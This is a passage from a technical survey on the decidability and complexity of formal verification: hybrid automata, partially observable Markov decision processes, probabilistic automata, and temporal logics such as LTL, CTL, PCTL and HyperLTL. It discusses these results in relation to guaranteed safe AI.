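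In two dimensions, an algorithm can always decide reachability, which is whether the system can get from one given state to another. Paths in a plane cannot cross, so if a path keeps returning to the same boundary, each crossing must either lie further along in the same direction or repeat an earlier one. The algorithm can therefore compute where the path leads. This argument fails in three dimensions, where paths can pass over and under one another. *On some relations between dynamical systems and transition systems* (1994) proves that a three-dimensional system of this kind can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so reachability is undecidable in three dimensions.

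With more dimensions, the problem can become even harder. A path can cross infinitely many boundaries in a finite time, just as Achilles passes infinitely many of the tortoise's earlier positions before he catches up. Asarin and Maler use this in *Achilles and the Tortoise Climbing Up the Arithmetical Hierarchy* to encode questions at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not answer most of these questions.

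The planar class can describe two interacting quantities, such as the levels of two connected tanks, as long as the rates are constant within each region. Its algorithm does not extend to a third tank.

### Realistic motion with full resets

The classes so far describe motion with constant rates or ranges of rates, which only crudely approximates most physics. Water draining through a hole in the bottom of a tank slows down as the level falls. In an idealised tank, the level after time t is (√h₀ − kt)² until the tank is empty, where h₀ is the starting level and k depends on the size of the hole. *O-minimal* systems can express this formula exactly.

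A theory of the real numbers is o-minimal if every set of numbers that its formulas can define consists of finitely many points and intervals. Formulas built from polynomials, such as the one for the draining tank, define only sets of this kind. A theory that includes the sine function over all time is not o-minimal, because sine is zero at infinitely many separate points. An o-minimal theory can therefore describe a pendulum's motion over a limited period, but not a pendulum that swings forever.

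Lafferriere, Pappas and Sastry prove in *O-Minimal Hybrid Systems* (2000) that o-minimal hybrid systems always have a finite *bisimulation*, a division of the states into groups such that any two states in the same group can move to the same groups. The regions of a timed automaton are an example. A finite bisimulation reduces reachability to a finite search, but one still has to compute the groups. Algorithms exist for theories built from polynomials, but nobody knows whether the theory is decidable if it also includes the exponential function.

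O-minimal hybrid systems are severely restricted. *Reachability Problems on Extended O-Minimal Hybrid Automata* (2005) points out that every jump must reset all continuous variables to values that do not depend on the old ones. Brihaye and Michaux (2005) use this restriction to analyse the motion in each location separately. Because of the resets, a timer cannot keep running across a jump, as it can in an initialized rectangular automaton, which needs to reset only the variables whose range of rates changes. For example, if event c is a jump, a timed automaton can express the requirement that d comes more than two time units after b, with c in between, but an o-minimal automaton cannot.

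Later classes relax this in exchange for other limits. Vladimerou, Prabhakar and colleagues, in *STORMED hybrid systems*, let variables keep their values through a jump, but require steady motion in some direction and limit the number of jumps. A battery that only discharges during a mission with a few manoeuvres might qualify, but a tank that the supplier refills indefinitely does not. *Verification of Bounded Discrete Horizon Hybrid Automata* also limits the number of jumps, and argues that such models suit modern real-time and embedded systems. Casagrande, Piazza and Mishra, in *Semi-Algebraic Constant Reset Hybrid Automata*, keep the full resets but allow a wider range of motion. Reachability remains decidable even though their systems need not have a finite bisimulation, so the decidable classes may extend somewhat further than the region method suggests.

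### How much of a real system fits

The obvious objection is that these languages can't express enough physics. Engineers want to model realistic motion that continues through a change of mode, but each class above limits either how realistic the motion can be or how it can continue through the change.

The nitrogen tank's level, for example, has only 55 values in the plain net, so each value can be part of a location. Suppose the supplier knows that a tanker always arrives within seven hours of an order, and that at least an hour passes between the loss of one unit and the next. Both facts are constraints on clocks, so an algorithm can decide whether the tank can ever run dry. The model with exponential delays could only give a probability.

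The pressure is much harder to include because every draw changes the rate at which it rises, and an initialized automaton would have to discard the current pressure value each time. The modeller could instead use one wide range of rates that covers every level. A proof that the valve stays closed in that model would be valid, but the model would provide little information about how often the valve opens in a half-full tank.

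Supporters of restricted languages can reply that many important questions are about timing, which these languages handle well. For example, computers in a network have clocks that run slightly fast or slow, and many communication protocols assume a limit on this drift, such as a rate between 0.99 and 1.01. This range never changes, so the automaton is initialized without any resets, and the restriction doesn't limit the modeller here. Henzinger and colleagues cite a protocol of this kind in Philips audio components, which Pei-Hsin Ho and Howard Wong-Toi verified with the tool HyTech.

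This reply is convincing for protocols, but HyTech's record also weakens the case for staying inside a decidable class. The tool accepts a larger class of automata, for which its search may never stop, yet Henzinger and colleagues report that it has verified many systems of practical interest. Its users often did not need the guarantee that the search would end, which a decidable class provides.

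Recent work has extended what algorithms can do within the restricted classes. *Deciding the synthesis problem for hybrid games through bisimulation* (2024) treats the system and its environment as opponents in a game, where the problem is to decide whether the system has a strategy that meets its specification whatever the environment does. This is harder than checking an existing controller. The paper proves that the problem is decidable for specifications in linear temporal logic if the automaton is initialized and every variable has one exact rate in each location. The proof again reduces the problem to clocks.

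*Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models (Full Version)* (2020) adapts the two-counter construction to stochastic hybrid systems, which include chance. It proves that no algorithm can decide even qualitative reachability, which is whether the probability of reaching a state is exactly 0 or exactly 1, for every such system.

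## The case for restricted languages: decisions under partial observation

The undecidability proofs above rely on variables that take real values. But a model with a few states and no continuous change can be just as hard to analyse if the decision-maker can't see which state the system is in. Hidden state is common in practice. Doctors see symptoms and test results but not the disease, and a collision-avoidance system has only noisy measurements of the other aircraft's position.

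The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research into AI. A POMDP has finite sets of states, actions and signals. For each state and action, it gives the probability of every combination of next state and signal. The decision-maker sees the signals but not the state, so a policy must base each action on the history of earlier actions and signals. If every signal identifies the state, the POMDP is an ordinary MDP.

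### Belief states

MIT's *Probabilistic discrete partially observable domains* (2023) uses a standard teaching example in which a tiger is behind one of two doors, each with probability 0.5. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, and opening the other door earns 10. The decision-maker can listen first, which subtracts 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time.

A *belief state* is the probability of each state given the history so far. Suppose the decision-maker listens once and hears the tiger on the left. This signal has probability 0.85 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 if it is on the right, so the new belief that it is on the left is

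(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85

A second signal from the left raises this to

(0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97

After one signal, opening the right-hand door earns 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. After two, it earns about 6.7.

The belief state contains everything in the history that matters for the future. One can therefore treat a POMDP as a fully observable MDP whose states are beliefs, but this MDP may have infinitely many states. In the tiger example, a signal from the left and one from the right cancel out, so the belief depends only on how many more signals came from one side than from the other. Each signal from one side multiplies the odds that the tiger is there by 17/3. Each value of the difference therefore gives a different belief, and no number of signals raises the probability to exactly 1.

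A problem with infinitely many beliefs can still be decidable. A timed automaton also has infinitely many states, but Alur and Dill showed how to sort them into finitely many regions. No such method works for POMDPs in general. The proof starts from a simpler kind of machine.

### Probabilistic automata

A *probabilistic automaton* reads a word one symbol at a time, has finitely many states, and may flip coins to choose its next state. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, represents each symbol by a matrix of transition probabilities. If π is the starting distribution and f is a vector with a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for every other state, the automaton accepts a word with probability

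πᵀ M₁ M₂ … Mₘ f

where M₁ to Mₘ are the matrices for the word's m symbols. The *emptiness problem* asks whether the automaton accepts any word with a probability above a threshold λ.

Searching through the states answers this for an automaton without coins, but with coins the problem is undecidable for every λ strictly between 0 and 1. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved this in 1969, and Anne Condon and Richard Lipton proved it independently twenty years later. In *The Unbounded Power Of Randomness*, Lipton (2009) recalls that he first guessed the problem was decidable, because he had worked on similar problems that were.

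Condon and Lipton's proof uses the two-counter machine again. A hybrid automaton can store the counters in its clocks, but a probabilistic automaton cannot store a large number, so the input word contains a complete run of the machine and the automaton checks it. Each counter value is written as a block of repeated symbols. The automaton needs only a few states to check that the run starts correctly, follows the program and halts. It is harder to check the lengths of the blocks, for example to confirm that a counter kept its value from one step to the next.

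The automaton compares lengths by flipping coins. Suppose it reads i copies of the symbol a and then j copies of b. In Rote's version, two sides compete, each with two fair coins:

- **"Different"** flips one coin twice for every a and the other coin twice for every b.
- **"Same"** flips both of its coins once for every symbol, whether a or b.

A side scores if at least one of its coins lands heads every time and neither of the other side's coins does. If i = j, all four coins get the same number of flips, so the two sides are equally likely to score. If i = 10 and j = 22, one of the coins for "different" gets only 20 flips and lands heads every time with probability 2⁻²⁰. Both coins for "same" get 32 flips, so the probability that either always lands heads is at most 2⁻³¹. "Different" is therefore at least 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as likely to score. The automaton also counts both blocks modulo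 12, which detects every difference that is not a multiple of 12. Any remaining difference is at least 12, so the advantage is never smaller than in this example.

Usually neither "same" nor "different" scores in a test. The automaton runs this test for every pair of blocks it must compare in a run. It records a vote for "correct" if "same" scores in every test, and a vote for "incorrect" if "different" scores in every test. Both votes are extremely rare, so the word repeats the run many times. The automaton accepts the word at the first vote for "correct" and rejects it after ten votes for "incorrect".

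If the run is genuine, both votes are equally likely, so the probability of ten votes for "incorrect" before one for "correct" is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. With enough repetitions, the automaton accepts the word with probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, any run in a word must contain an error, and the automaton rejects every word with probability at least 0.99. An algorithm for the emptiness problem could therefore decide whether the machine halts.

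Rote proves that the problem remains undecidable when the number of states is limited, even for one fixed automaton with 11 states and 53 symbols where only the starting distribution varies. But the words in Condon and Lipton's proof are very long. Rote estimates that a run of m steps needs about 5 × 4^(m²) repetitions, which is about 8 × 10⁶⁰ for a machine that halts after ten steps. The proof therefore has little bearing on plans short enough for anyone to carry out.

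### From automata to planning

*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) applies this result to planning. A probabilistic automaton is a POMDP whose actions are the automaton's symbols and whose signals carry no information. *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, 2017) points out that a strategy for such a "blind" POMDP is just a word, because the decision-maker learns nothing that could change the next action.

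To complete the reduction, we can add a "stop" action that leads from every accepting state to a goal and from every other state to a dead end. Some plan then reaches the goal with a probability above λ if and only if the automaton accepts some word with a probability above λ. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether such a plan exists. As with hybrid automata, a search through longer and longer plans eventually finds one if one exists, but may run forever if none does.

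The same idea covers other ways of judging a plan. The probability of success equals the expected total reward if reaching the goal earns a single reward of 1, and the long-run average reward if every step spent at the goal earns 1. Madani and colleagues prove undecidability for total reward with and without discounting, for average reward, and for avoiding given states, which is the closest of these to a safety specification.

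Approximating the best probability of success is also impossible in general. In Condon and Lipton's construction, this probability is either above 0.99 or at most 0.01, so an algorithm that estimated it to within 0.49 would solve the halting problem. Fijalkow proves a similar result about the *value* of an automaton, the highest acceptance probability that its words reach or approach. No algorithm can answer "yes" whenever the value is 1 and "no" whenever it is at most 1/2, even if it may give any answer, or run forever, when the value lies in between.

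### Deadlines and discounting

These proofs need plans of unlimited length. If the process stops after a fixed number of steps, there are only finitely many histories, and an algorithm can compare the actions available after each. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that computing an optimal policy is then PSPACE-complete, but in P if the state is visible. The algorithm can follow one history at a time, which takes little memory, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

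Discounting has a similar effect. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1 and counts for 0.95 times as much with every step of delay. The rewards after the first n steps are then worth at most 0.95ⁿ / (1 − 0.95) = 20 × 0.95ⁿ in total. This falls below 0.01 at n = 149, so an algorithm can compute the value of the best policy to within 0.01 by looking only 149 steps ahead. Whether the value is strictly above a given threshold remains undecidable, because the value may equal the threshold exactly, and then no finite precision settles the question.

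Discounting helps less than it seems to. Even with only two actions and two signals, there are more than 10⁸⁹ histories before the 149th action, so the direct method is infeasible and any practical algorithm must avoid considering most of them. Discounting is also poorly suited to safety, because an accident 149 steps from now counts for about 0.05% as much as an immediate one. If each step takes a second, that accident is about two and a half minutes away.

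### Asking only about certainty

The exact probabilities don't matter if the specification must hold with probability 1. For a specification such as "never enter a bad state", the decision-maker only needs to track the set of possible states, called the *belief support*. A POMDP with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports, or about a million for 20 states, so an exhaustive search always ends.

More complicated specifications can require the agent to remember more and more. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, give an example in which the agent can either wait or commit. If it commits after n consecutive signals of a certain kind, it fails with probability 1/2ⁿ. The agent must succeed infinitely often and fail only finitely often. It can do this with probability 1 by waiting for one signal in the first round, two in the second, and so on, because the expected number of failures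 is then 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent with finite memory can only count signals up to some limit, so its probability of failure each time it commits never falls below a certain level, and it fails infinitely often.

Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, argue that policies with infinite memory are irrelevant in practice because engineers can build only finite controllers. They ask whether some finite-memory policy meets a specification with probability 1, or with any probability above 0. Restricting policies to finite memory makes both problems decidable for every specification in linear temporal logic, and EXPTIME-complete when specifications are encoded in a standard way. But the memory may have to be very large. For a model with ten states and the simplest specifications they consider,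 their upper bound is 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, memory states.

For thresholds between 0 and 1, the problem remains undecidable even when controllers are restricted to finite memory. In the reduction above, a successful plan is a finite word followed by "stop", which a finite controller can carry out.

Chatterjee and colleagues also argue that whether a policy can meet a requirement with probability 1 does not depend on the exact transition probabilities, so the answer is robust. This helps a modeller who knows which failures are possible but not how often they occur. But for a noisy system, the answer is often no. In the tiger example, the tiger could still be behind either door however long the decision-maker listens, so no policy that ever opens a door is safe with probability 1.

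### States that reveal themselves

Belly and colleagues recover decidability by limiting how long the decision-maker can remain uncertain. They call a POMDP *weakly revealing* if, under every policy, the signals identify the current state infinitely often with probability 1. It is *strongly revealing* if every transition has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state. Their version of the tiger example adds a rare signal that occurs only when the tiger is on the left, and another that occurs only when it is on the right. The decision-maker can now wait for one of these signals and escape with probability 1.

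When the signals identify the state, the belief and its support contain the same information, so uncertainty cannot accumulate forever. For strongly revealing POMDPs, an algorithm can therefore use the supports alone to decide whether some policy meets a specification with probability 1. This problem is EXPTIME-complete for all the specifications that Chatterjee and colleagues consider.

For weakly revealing POMDPs, decidability depends on the specification. Belly and colleagues give each state a whole number, its priority, and accept a run if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. The problem is EXPTIME-complete if the priorities are 0, 1 and 2, but undecidable if they are 1, 2 and 3. The example with waiting and committing is weakly revealing and needs priorities 1, 2 and 3.

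A modeller can check in polynomial time whether a POMDP is strongly revealing. Belly and colleagues conjecture that revelation is common in practice, for example in systems that occasionally reset in a way the decision-maker can observe, but they leave this for future work. Many hidden facts that matter for safety don't seem to be revealed so reliably. A patient's undiagnosed allergy may not show until they take the drug that triggers it, and a small crack in a turbine blade may give no unambiguous signal before the blade breaks.

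The method can also show that some other POMDPs have no policy that meets the specification with probability 1. Adding a small chance of revelation to every transition only helps the decision-maker, so if no such policy exists in the altered model, none exists in the original. But a policy that works in the altered model may fail in the original, so the method can't establish that the original has one.

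Adding nondeterminism, in the form of an opponent whose choices are unknown, also makes the problem undecidable again, even if every transition may reveal the new state. Belly and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such games become decidable if the state is certain to become known within a bounded number of steps. This requirement is much stronger, but a system with regular full inspections might meet it.

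### Checking a given controller

All the undecidability results in this section concern finding a policy or deciding whether one exists. Checking an existing finite-memory controller is much easier. The controller chooses its action based on its current memory state and updates that state after each signal. The system's state and the controller's memory state together determine the probabilities of the next pair of states, so these pairs form a finite Markov chain, with n × m states if the system has n states and the controller has m.

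For the tiger, consider a controller that listens until one side leads by three signals and then opens the other door. It needs five memory states while listening, one for each lead from −2 to 2. With two positions for the tiger and two final outcomes, the chain has 12 states. Let xₖ be the probability of escape when the correct signals lead by k. Then

xₖ = 0.85 xₖ₊₁ + 0.15 xₖ₋₁, with x₃ = 1 and x₋₃ = 0

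Solving these linear equations gives x₀ ≈ 0.995. The same calculation works for other required leads:

| Lead required | Probability of escape | Average number of listens | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 1.0 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.7 | 4.2 |

If the specification allows at most a 1% risk of meeting the tiger, the controllers that require a lead of three or four satisfy it and the other two do not. The proof does not require a search through the POMDP's infinitely many beliefs.

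*Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes, in discussing policy evaluation, that systems of linear equations can be solved in polynomial time, but the number of memory states can still be a problem. A neural network with 1,000 bits of memory is a finite controller with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ memory states, and a policy that consults its entire growing history has no limit on the number of states. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* studies policies with small descriptions over a finite number of steps. Evaluating such a policy is complete for PP, a class between NP (problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time) and PSPACE. Finding the best one is complete for a class that contains PP and is probably larger.

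The distinction matters for guaranteed safe AI because the verifier in Dalrymple and colleagues' definition assesses a policy it is given. A world model can therefore include a hidden disease or fault without making verification undecidable, as long as the model is finite and the AI system's memory is bounded. Developers can find the policy by any method, including machine learning, because the proof does not depend on how they found it.

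Nondeterminism complicates this somewhat. Suppose the water tank's controller is fixed but the household's choices are unknown. If the verifier assumes that the household can see everything, including the hidden state of the pump, the combined system is an ordinary MDP, and standard algorithms can compute the worst case in polynomial time. The resulting bound is sound because a real household, which sees less, can't do more harm. But it may be too pessimistic, since it covers a household that draws no water exactly when the switch is stuck. A modeller who wants a tighter bound can restrict the household to what it could really know. The verifier must then find the worst policy under partial observation, which is the undecidable problem again.

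## The case for restricted languages: the price of the specification logic

The controller in the tiger example only had to escape with high probability. Safety specifications usually require more than that, and the logic in which engineers write them adds its own difficulty to verification. Checking a finite model against a requirement can take little computation in one logic and a great deal in another. Some small additions to a logic even make questions about it undecidable.

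### One requirement in four logics

Temporal logics use a few operators to express requirements such as that a delivery vehicle must never enter a certain zone, or that its operator must eventually answer every alarm. G means "always", F means "eventually", X means "in the next state", and p U q means that p holds until q does.

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for programs in 1977, describes single runs. A system satisfies an LTL formula if every run does. *Computation tree logic* (CTL) describes the tree of possible futures that branches from each state. CTL pairs each temporal operator with A ("on every future") or E ("on some future"). CTL* lets the modeller combine these quantifiers and operators freely. *Probabilistic CTL* (PCTL) replaces A and E with probability thresholds.

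| Logic | The vehicle's requirement |
|---|---|
| LTL | G ¬zone ∧ G (alarm → F answered) |
| CTL | AG ¬zone ∧ AG (alarm → AF answered) |
| CTL* | A (G ¬zone ∧ G (alarm → F answered)) |
| PCTL | P=1 [G ¬zone] ∧ P=1 [G (alarm → P=1 [F answered])] |

The first three formulas mean the same thing, and the PCTL formula is slightly weaker. If the operator answers a waiting alarm with probability 0.1 in each step, then with probability 1 he eventually answers it, so the PCTL formula can hold. The first three fail because there is a possible run in which he never answers it.

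PCTL can also set a threshold for each alarm separately. The formula P=1 [G (alarm → P≥0.99 [F≤10 answered])] requires that after any alarm, the operator answers within ten steps with probability at least 0.99. In LTL, an engineer can only ask for the probability of the whole requirement. With 1,000 alarms, each with an independent 1% chance of a late answer, the probability that every answer is on time is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

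The CTL formula AG EF depot requires that the vehicle always be able to return to its depot. No LTL formula expresses this. A vehicle that in each step either keeps driving or goes to the depot for good meets the requirement. Closing the road to the depot leaves only the run in which the vehicle drives forever. This run was already possible, so every LTL formula that held for the first system still holds for the second, although the second violates the requirement. However, EF is a fairly weak guarantee, since the way to the depot may open only if another driver moves.

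The LTL formula F G parked requires that the vehicle eventually stay parked for good. Suppose the vehicle starts out parked, may make one trip at any time, and then stays parked. Every run meets the requirement, including the run in which it never leaves. The closest CTL formula, AF AG parked, is false here, because a vehicle that has not made its trip may still make it. No other CTL formula expresses the requirement either. CTL also cannot express strong fairness, as Vardi (1998) notes in *Linear vs. Branching Time*. Strong fairness requires, for example, that a vehicle that requests a charger infinitely often gets one infinitely often.

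### Labels and automata

The standard algorithm for CTL labels each state with the parts of the formula that are true there, starting with the smallest parts. For AG (alarm → AF answered), it works as follows:

1. Label the states in which the operator answers with "AF answered".
2. Give the same label to any state whose successors all have it, and repeat until nothing changes.
3. Label every state that has no alarm, or that has the label "AF answered", with "alarm → AF answered".
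4. The whole formula holds in a state if no path from it leads to a state without this last label.

If the system can remain in a state where an alarm is waiting, that state is its own successor, so it never gets the label in step 2 and the formula fails. Each operator takes about one pass through the model, so checking a formula of size n on a model with m states and transitions takes time proportional to m × n. Vardi credits this result to Clarke and Emerson and to Queille and Sifakis in *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*. With 20 operators and a million states and transitions, checking takes about 20 million steps.

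Labelling states does not work for LTL, because whether F G parked is true depends on the run, not just the current state. LTL therefore needs the method mentioned earlier, which builds an automaton that accepts the violating runs. For the vehicle, three automaton states are enough: "no violation yet", "has entered the zone" and "this alarm goes unanswered". When an alarm sounds, the automaton may stay in the first state or move to the third, where it can stay only while nobody answers. It accepts a run if some sequence of moves visits the second or third state infinitely often. Such automata are called Büchi automata.

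The model checker searches the combined model and automaton for a reachable cycle that passes through an accepting state. In the example, it finds a run in which an alarm sounds and the system waits forever.

In general, the automaton may have to track which parts of the formula are true, and n parts give up to 2ⁿ combinations. Vardi and Pierre Wolper showed in the 1980s that an automaton of roughly this size is always enough. LTL checking takes total time proportional to m × 2^(cn), where m is the size of the model and c is a constant, so it is linear in the model but exponential in the formula. *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases* (Demri and Schnoebelen, 2002) describes the problem as PSPACE-complete.

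Model checking for CTL* is also PSPACE-complete, according to Schnoebelen's *Model checking branching-time temporal logics*. CTL+ is a much smaller extension of CTL that lets the modeller combine several temporal operators under one A or E. It can express nothing that CTL cannot, but it can be much more concise. *Model checking CTL+ and FCTL is hard* (Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen, 2001) proves that model checking is NP-hard even for this extension.

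### Why the model usually dominates

The computational complexity of model checking also depends on the type of model. In the table below, the LTL rows for Markov chains and MDPs refer to checking whether the formula holds with probability 1. For an MDP, this must be true under every scheduler.

| Model | Logic | Cost in the model | Cost in the formula | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite system | CTL | linear | linear | P |
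| Finite system | LTL | linear | exponential | PSPACE-complete |
| Finite system | CTL* | linear | exponential | PSPACE-complete |
| Markov chain | PCTL | polynomial | linear | P |
| Markov chain | LTL | linear | exponential | PSPACE-complete |
| MDP | PCTL | polynomial | linear | P |
| MDP | LTL | quadratic | doubly exponential | 2EXPTIME-complete |

Checking PCTL takes little computation because the labelling method still works. The algorithm computes a probability for each operator instead of following successors. For a Markov chain, it solves linear equations, and for an MDP, it finds the best or worst scheduler.

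*The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) gives the results for LTL on probabilistic models. MDPs require more computation because the automaton is nondeterministic. When an alarm sounds, the automaton's correct move depends on whether anyone will answer it, and in an MDP this may depend on later chance events and choices. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis therefore convert the automaton into an almost deterministic one, which can make it exponentially larger again. If each operator in the formula doubles the size of the first automaton, five operators could lead to 2³² states, or about 4 billion, after the conversion, and twenty could lead to a number of states more than 300,000 digits long.

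The vehicle's requirement is far from this worst case, since a deterministic automaton for it needs only three states: "no alarm waiting", "alarm waiting" and "has entered the zone". *Complexity of Model Checking MDPs against LTL Specifications* studies fragments of LTL with better guarantees, including one for which the automaton is only exponentially large.

On an ordinary finite system, a formula with 20 operators multiplies the worst-case work by about 2²⁰, or roughly a million. But a controller with only 40 on-off variables, or five bytes of memory, has 2⁴⁰ possible states, or about a trillion. This exponential growth in the number of states is called *state explosion*. An extra on-off variable and an extra operator can each double the work, but real systems have far more variables than their requirements have operators. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis note that programs tend to be large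 and specifications short.

Long specifications are also easier to divide than models. If a requirement consists of two 10-operator formulas joined by "and", the engineer can check them separately, which makes the combined factor about 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 instead of a million. She usually can't split the model this way, because its parts interact.

CTL's advantage over LTL shrinks further if the input is a compact description of the model rather than a list of states, because checking is then PSPACE-complete for both logics. The complexity of LTL checking also depends on the model's shape. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) recounts that LTL checking is PSPACE-hard for models with two distinct cycles whose states can all reach one another. Without such cycles, LTL checking is in coNP, the class of problems where every "no" answer has a short proof checkable in polynomial time.

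### Exact times and deadlines

Engineers also want to know whether their requirements contradict each other. This is the *satisfiability* problem, the problem of deciding whether anything could meet a formula. In LTL it is no harder than model checking, because a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation holds in a model that allows every run. The same argument applies to logics with real-valued time, so if satisfiability is undecidable for one of them, model checking is too.

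*Metric temporal logic* (MTL) adds time intervals to LTL's temporal operators. It can express that the operator answers an alarm within five seconds, or exactly five seconds later. Rajeev Alur and Thomas Henzinger showed that when time takes real values, satisfiability is undecidable for MTL but decidable for its fragment MITL, which forbids exact times. *Expressive Completeness of Metric Temporal Logic* (2012) explains that adding "in exactly one time unit" to LTL makes satisfiability undecidable, while adding "within one time unit" gives a decidable logic as expressive as MITL.

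Exact timing lets a formula describe a computer's memory. Any number of events can occur within one second, so their pattern can encode an arbitrarily large memory. The formula can then require the pattern to recur exactly one second later, with only the changes made by one instruction. If the timing is only approximate, events can shift and change order, and the pattern is lost.

Ouaknine and Worrell, in *On the decidability and complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over finite words*, study a weaker version whose formulas refer only to the future and constrain only the moments at which events occur. Such a formula can require a copy of every event but cannot prevent extra events between the copies. Satisfiability is then decidable for finite runs, although the time needed to decide it can grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. For infinite runs, satisfiability is undecidable,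 according to *Openness And Partial Adjacency In One Variable TPTL* (2024).

Giving up exact times seems a small loss in practice, since no operator or controller can respond after exactly five seconds. MITL can still state that the response comes after 4.9 to 5.1 seconds. Even so, *Real-time and Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2010) reports that satisfiability and model checking for MITL are EXPSPACE-complete, so they can require exponential memory. Full MTL has the same complexity if time advances in whole ticks. Ticks therefore help with MTL, although they did not lower the complexity class for timed automata.

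### Requirements that compare runs

LTL formulas judge each run separately, so they cannot state that a vehicle always reacts in the same way to the same sensor readings. It may brake in one run and drive on in another, and either reaction may be acceptable by itself. HyperLTL can compare runs:

∀π ∀π′: G (in(π) ↔ in(π′)) → G (out(π) ↔ out(π′))

This formula requires any two runs with the same inputs to have the same outputs. *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL\* is Even Harder* (Fortin, Kuijer and colleagues, 2023) uses it as an introductory example and mentions that researchers have used such logics to detect devices that cheat in emissions tests. A verifier can check the formula by exploring pairs of states. A model with a million states has at most a trillion such pairs.

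Checking a formula takes much more computation when it mixes "for all" and "there exists". Suppose nobody watching the vehicle should be able to tell whether it carries valuable goods. For every run with such a load, there must be a run without one that looks the same from outside. A standard method follows a run with the load and tracks the set of states that a matching run could be in, and a model with only 40 states has about a trillion such sets.

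*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) shows that each further alternation between "for all" and "there exists" adds another exponential to the bound on the memory needed to check a model against a formula. This bound is only one exponential lower in the size of the model than in the size of the formula, so the earlier reassurance that the exponential growth is only in the size of a short formula no longer applies.

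Satisfiability is harder still. In *Deciding Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner and Hahn (2016) find that it is PSPACE-complete for formulas without quantifier alternation, EXPSPACE-complete if every "there exists" comes before every "for all", and undecidable in the opposite order. They point out that many practical requirements need no alternation. But *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) places important secrecy requirements, including the kind in the example, in the undecidable class.

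### Probabilities that store numbers

PCTL formulas can be checked efficiently on a finite Markov chain, but for about 30 years nobody knew whether an algorithm could decide if some Markov chain satisfies a given formula. Chodil and Kučera (2025), in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, prove that no algorithm can, even if the only temporal operators are F and G. The problem lies beyond the arithmetical hierarchy, so no sound proof system can derive every PCTL formula that holds in all Markov chains.

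The proof uses a version of the two-counter machine. The hybrid automaton stored its counters in clocks, but here the counters are probabilities. Chodil and Kučera (2024), in *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable*, add one to a counter by replacing its probability v with (1 − q)/(1 − v), where q is a constant. If q is 13/16 and 0.5 stands for zero, then 0.375 stands for one, 0.3 for two and about 0.268 for three. The values keep falling toward 0.25 but never reach it, so every whole number has its own probability.

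Each counter also needs a second probability. Otherwise, a chain could replace a state with the right value with several states whose values are wrong but average to the right one. The pairs of probabilities are corners of a convex shape, and a corner is never an average of other points in the shape.

If the thresholds are only 0 and 1, satisfiability is EXPTIME-complete. Allowing other thresholds has a similar effect on *strategy synthesis*, in which an algorithm looks for a strategy that makes an MDP satisfy a PCTL formula. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, in *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives*, show how the difficulty depends on the strategies allowed:

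- **No memory or randomness:** NP-complete.
- **Randomness but no memory:** in PSPACE.
- **Finite memory:** undecidable.
- **Unlimited memory:** undecidable, and beyond the arithmetical hierarchy.

Even when the state of the MDP is fully visible, a single threshold such as 5/8, together with a few operators that use 0 and 1, is enough to make the problem undecidable. Brázdil, Forejt and Kučera, in *Controller Synthesis and Verification for Markov Decision Processes*, find that the problem is EXPTIME-complete with unlimited memory if all thresholds are 0 or 1. Song, Feng and Zhang instead recover decidability by restricting the goals to *co-safe* properties, which a finite part of a run can establish, such as reaching a target.

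This is consistent with the polynomial complexity the table gives for PCTL on MDPs, because ordinary model checking considers all schedulers afresh for each probability operator, while synthesis must find one strategy that satisfies all the nested operators together. Once a designer has a finite-memory strategy, checking it takes little computation, as it did for POMDPs.

### Linear time against branching time

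Researchers have argued since the early 1980s about whether specifications should describe runs, as in LTL, or trees of futures, as in CTL. In 1958, Saul Kripke, then a high-school student, had already written to the logician Arthur Prior that time should look like a tree rather than a line if the future is not determined.

Supporters of branching logics could point out that CTL has a faster algorithm and can state that something remains possible. Branching logics also suit *symbolic* model checkers, which handle whole sets of states at once. Kupferman and Vardi (2005) explain in *From Linear Time to Branching Time* that these tools work by repeatedly updating such sets. One branching logic convenient for this purpose has a fragment that the tools can check in time linear in the size of the system. According to Vardi, many people in the debate believed that specifying is easier in LTL but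 verifying is easier in CTL.

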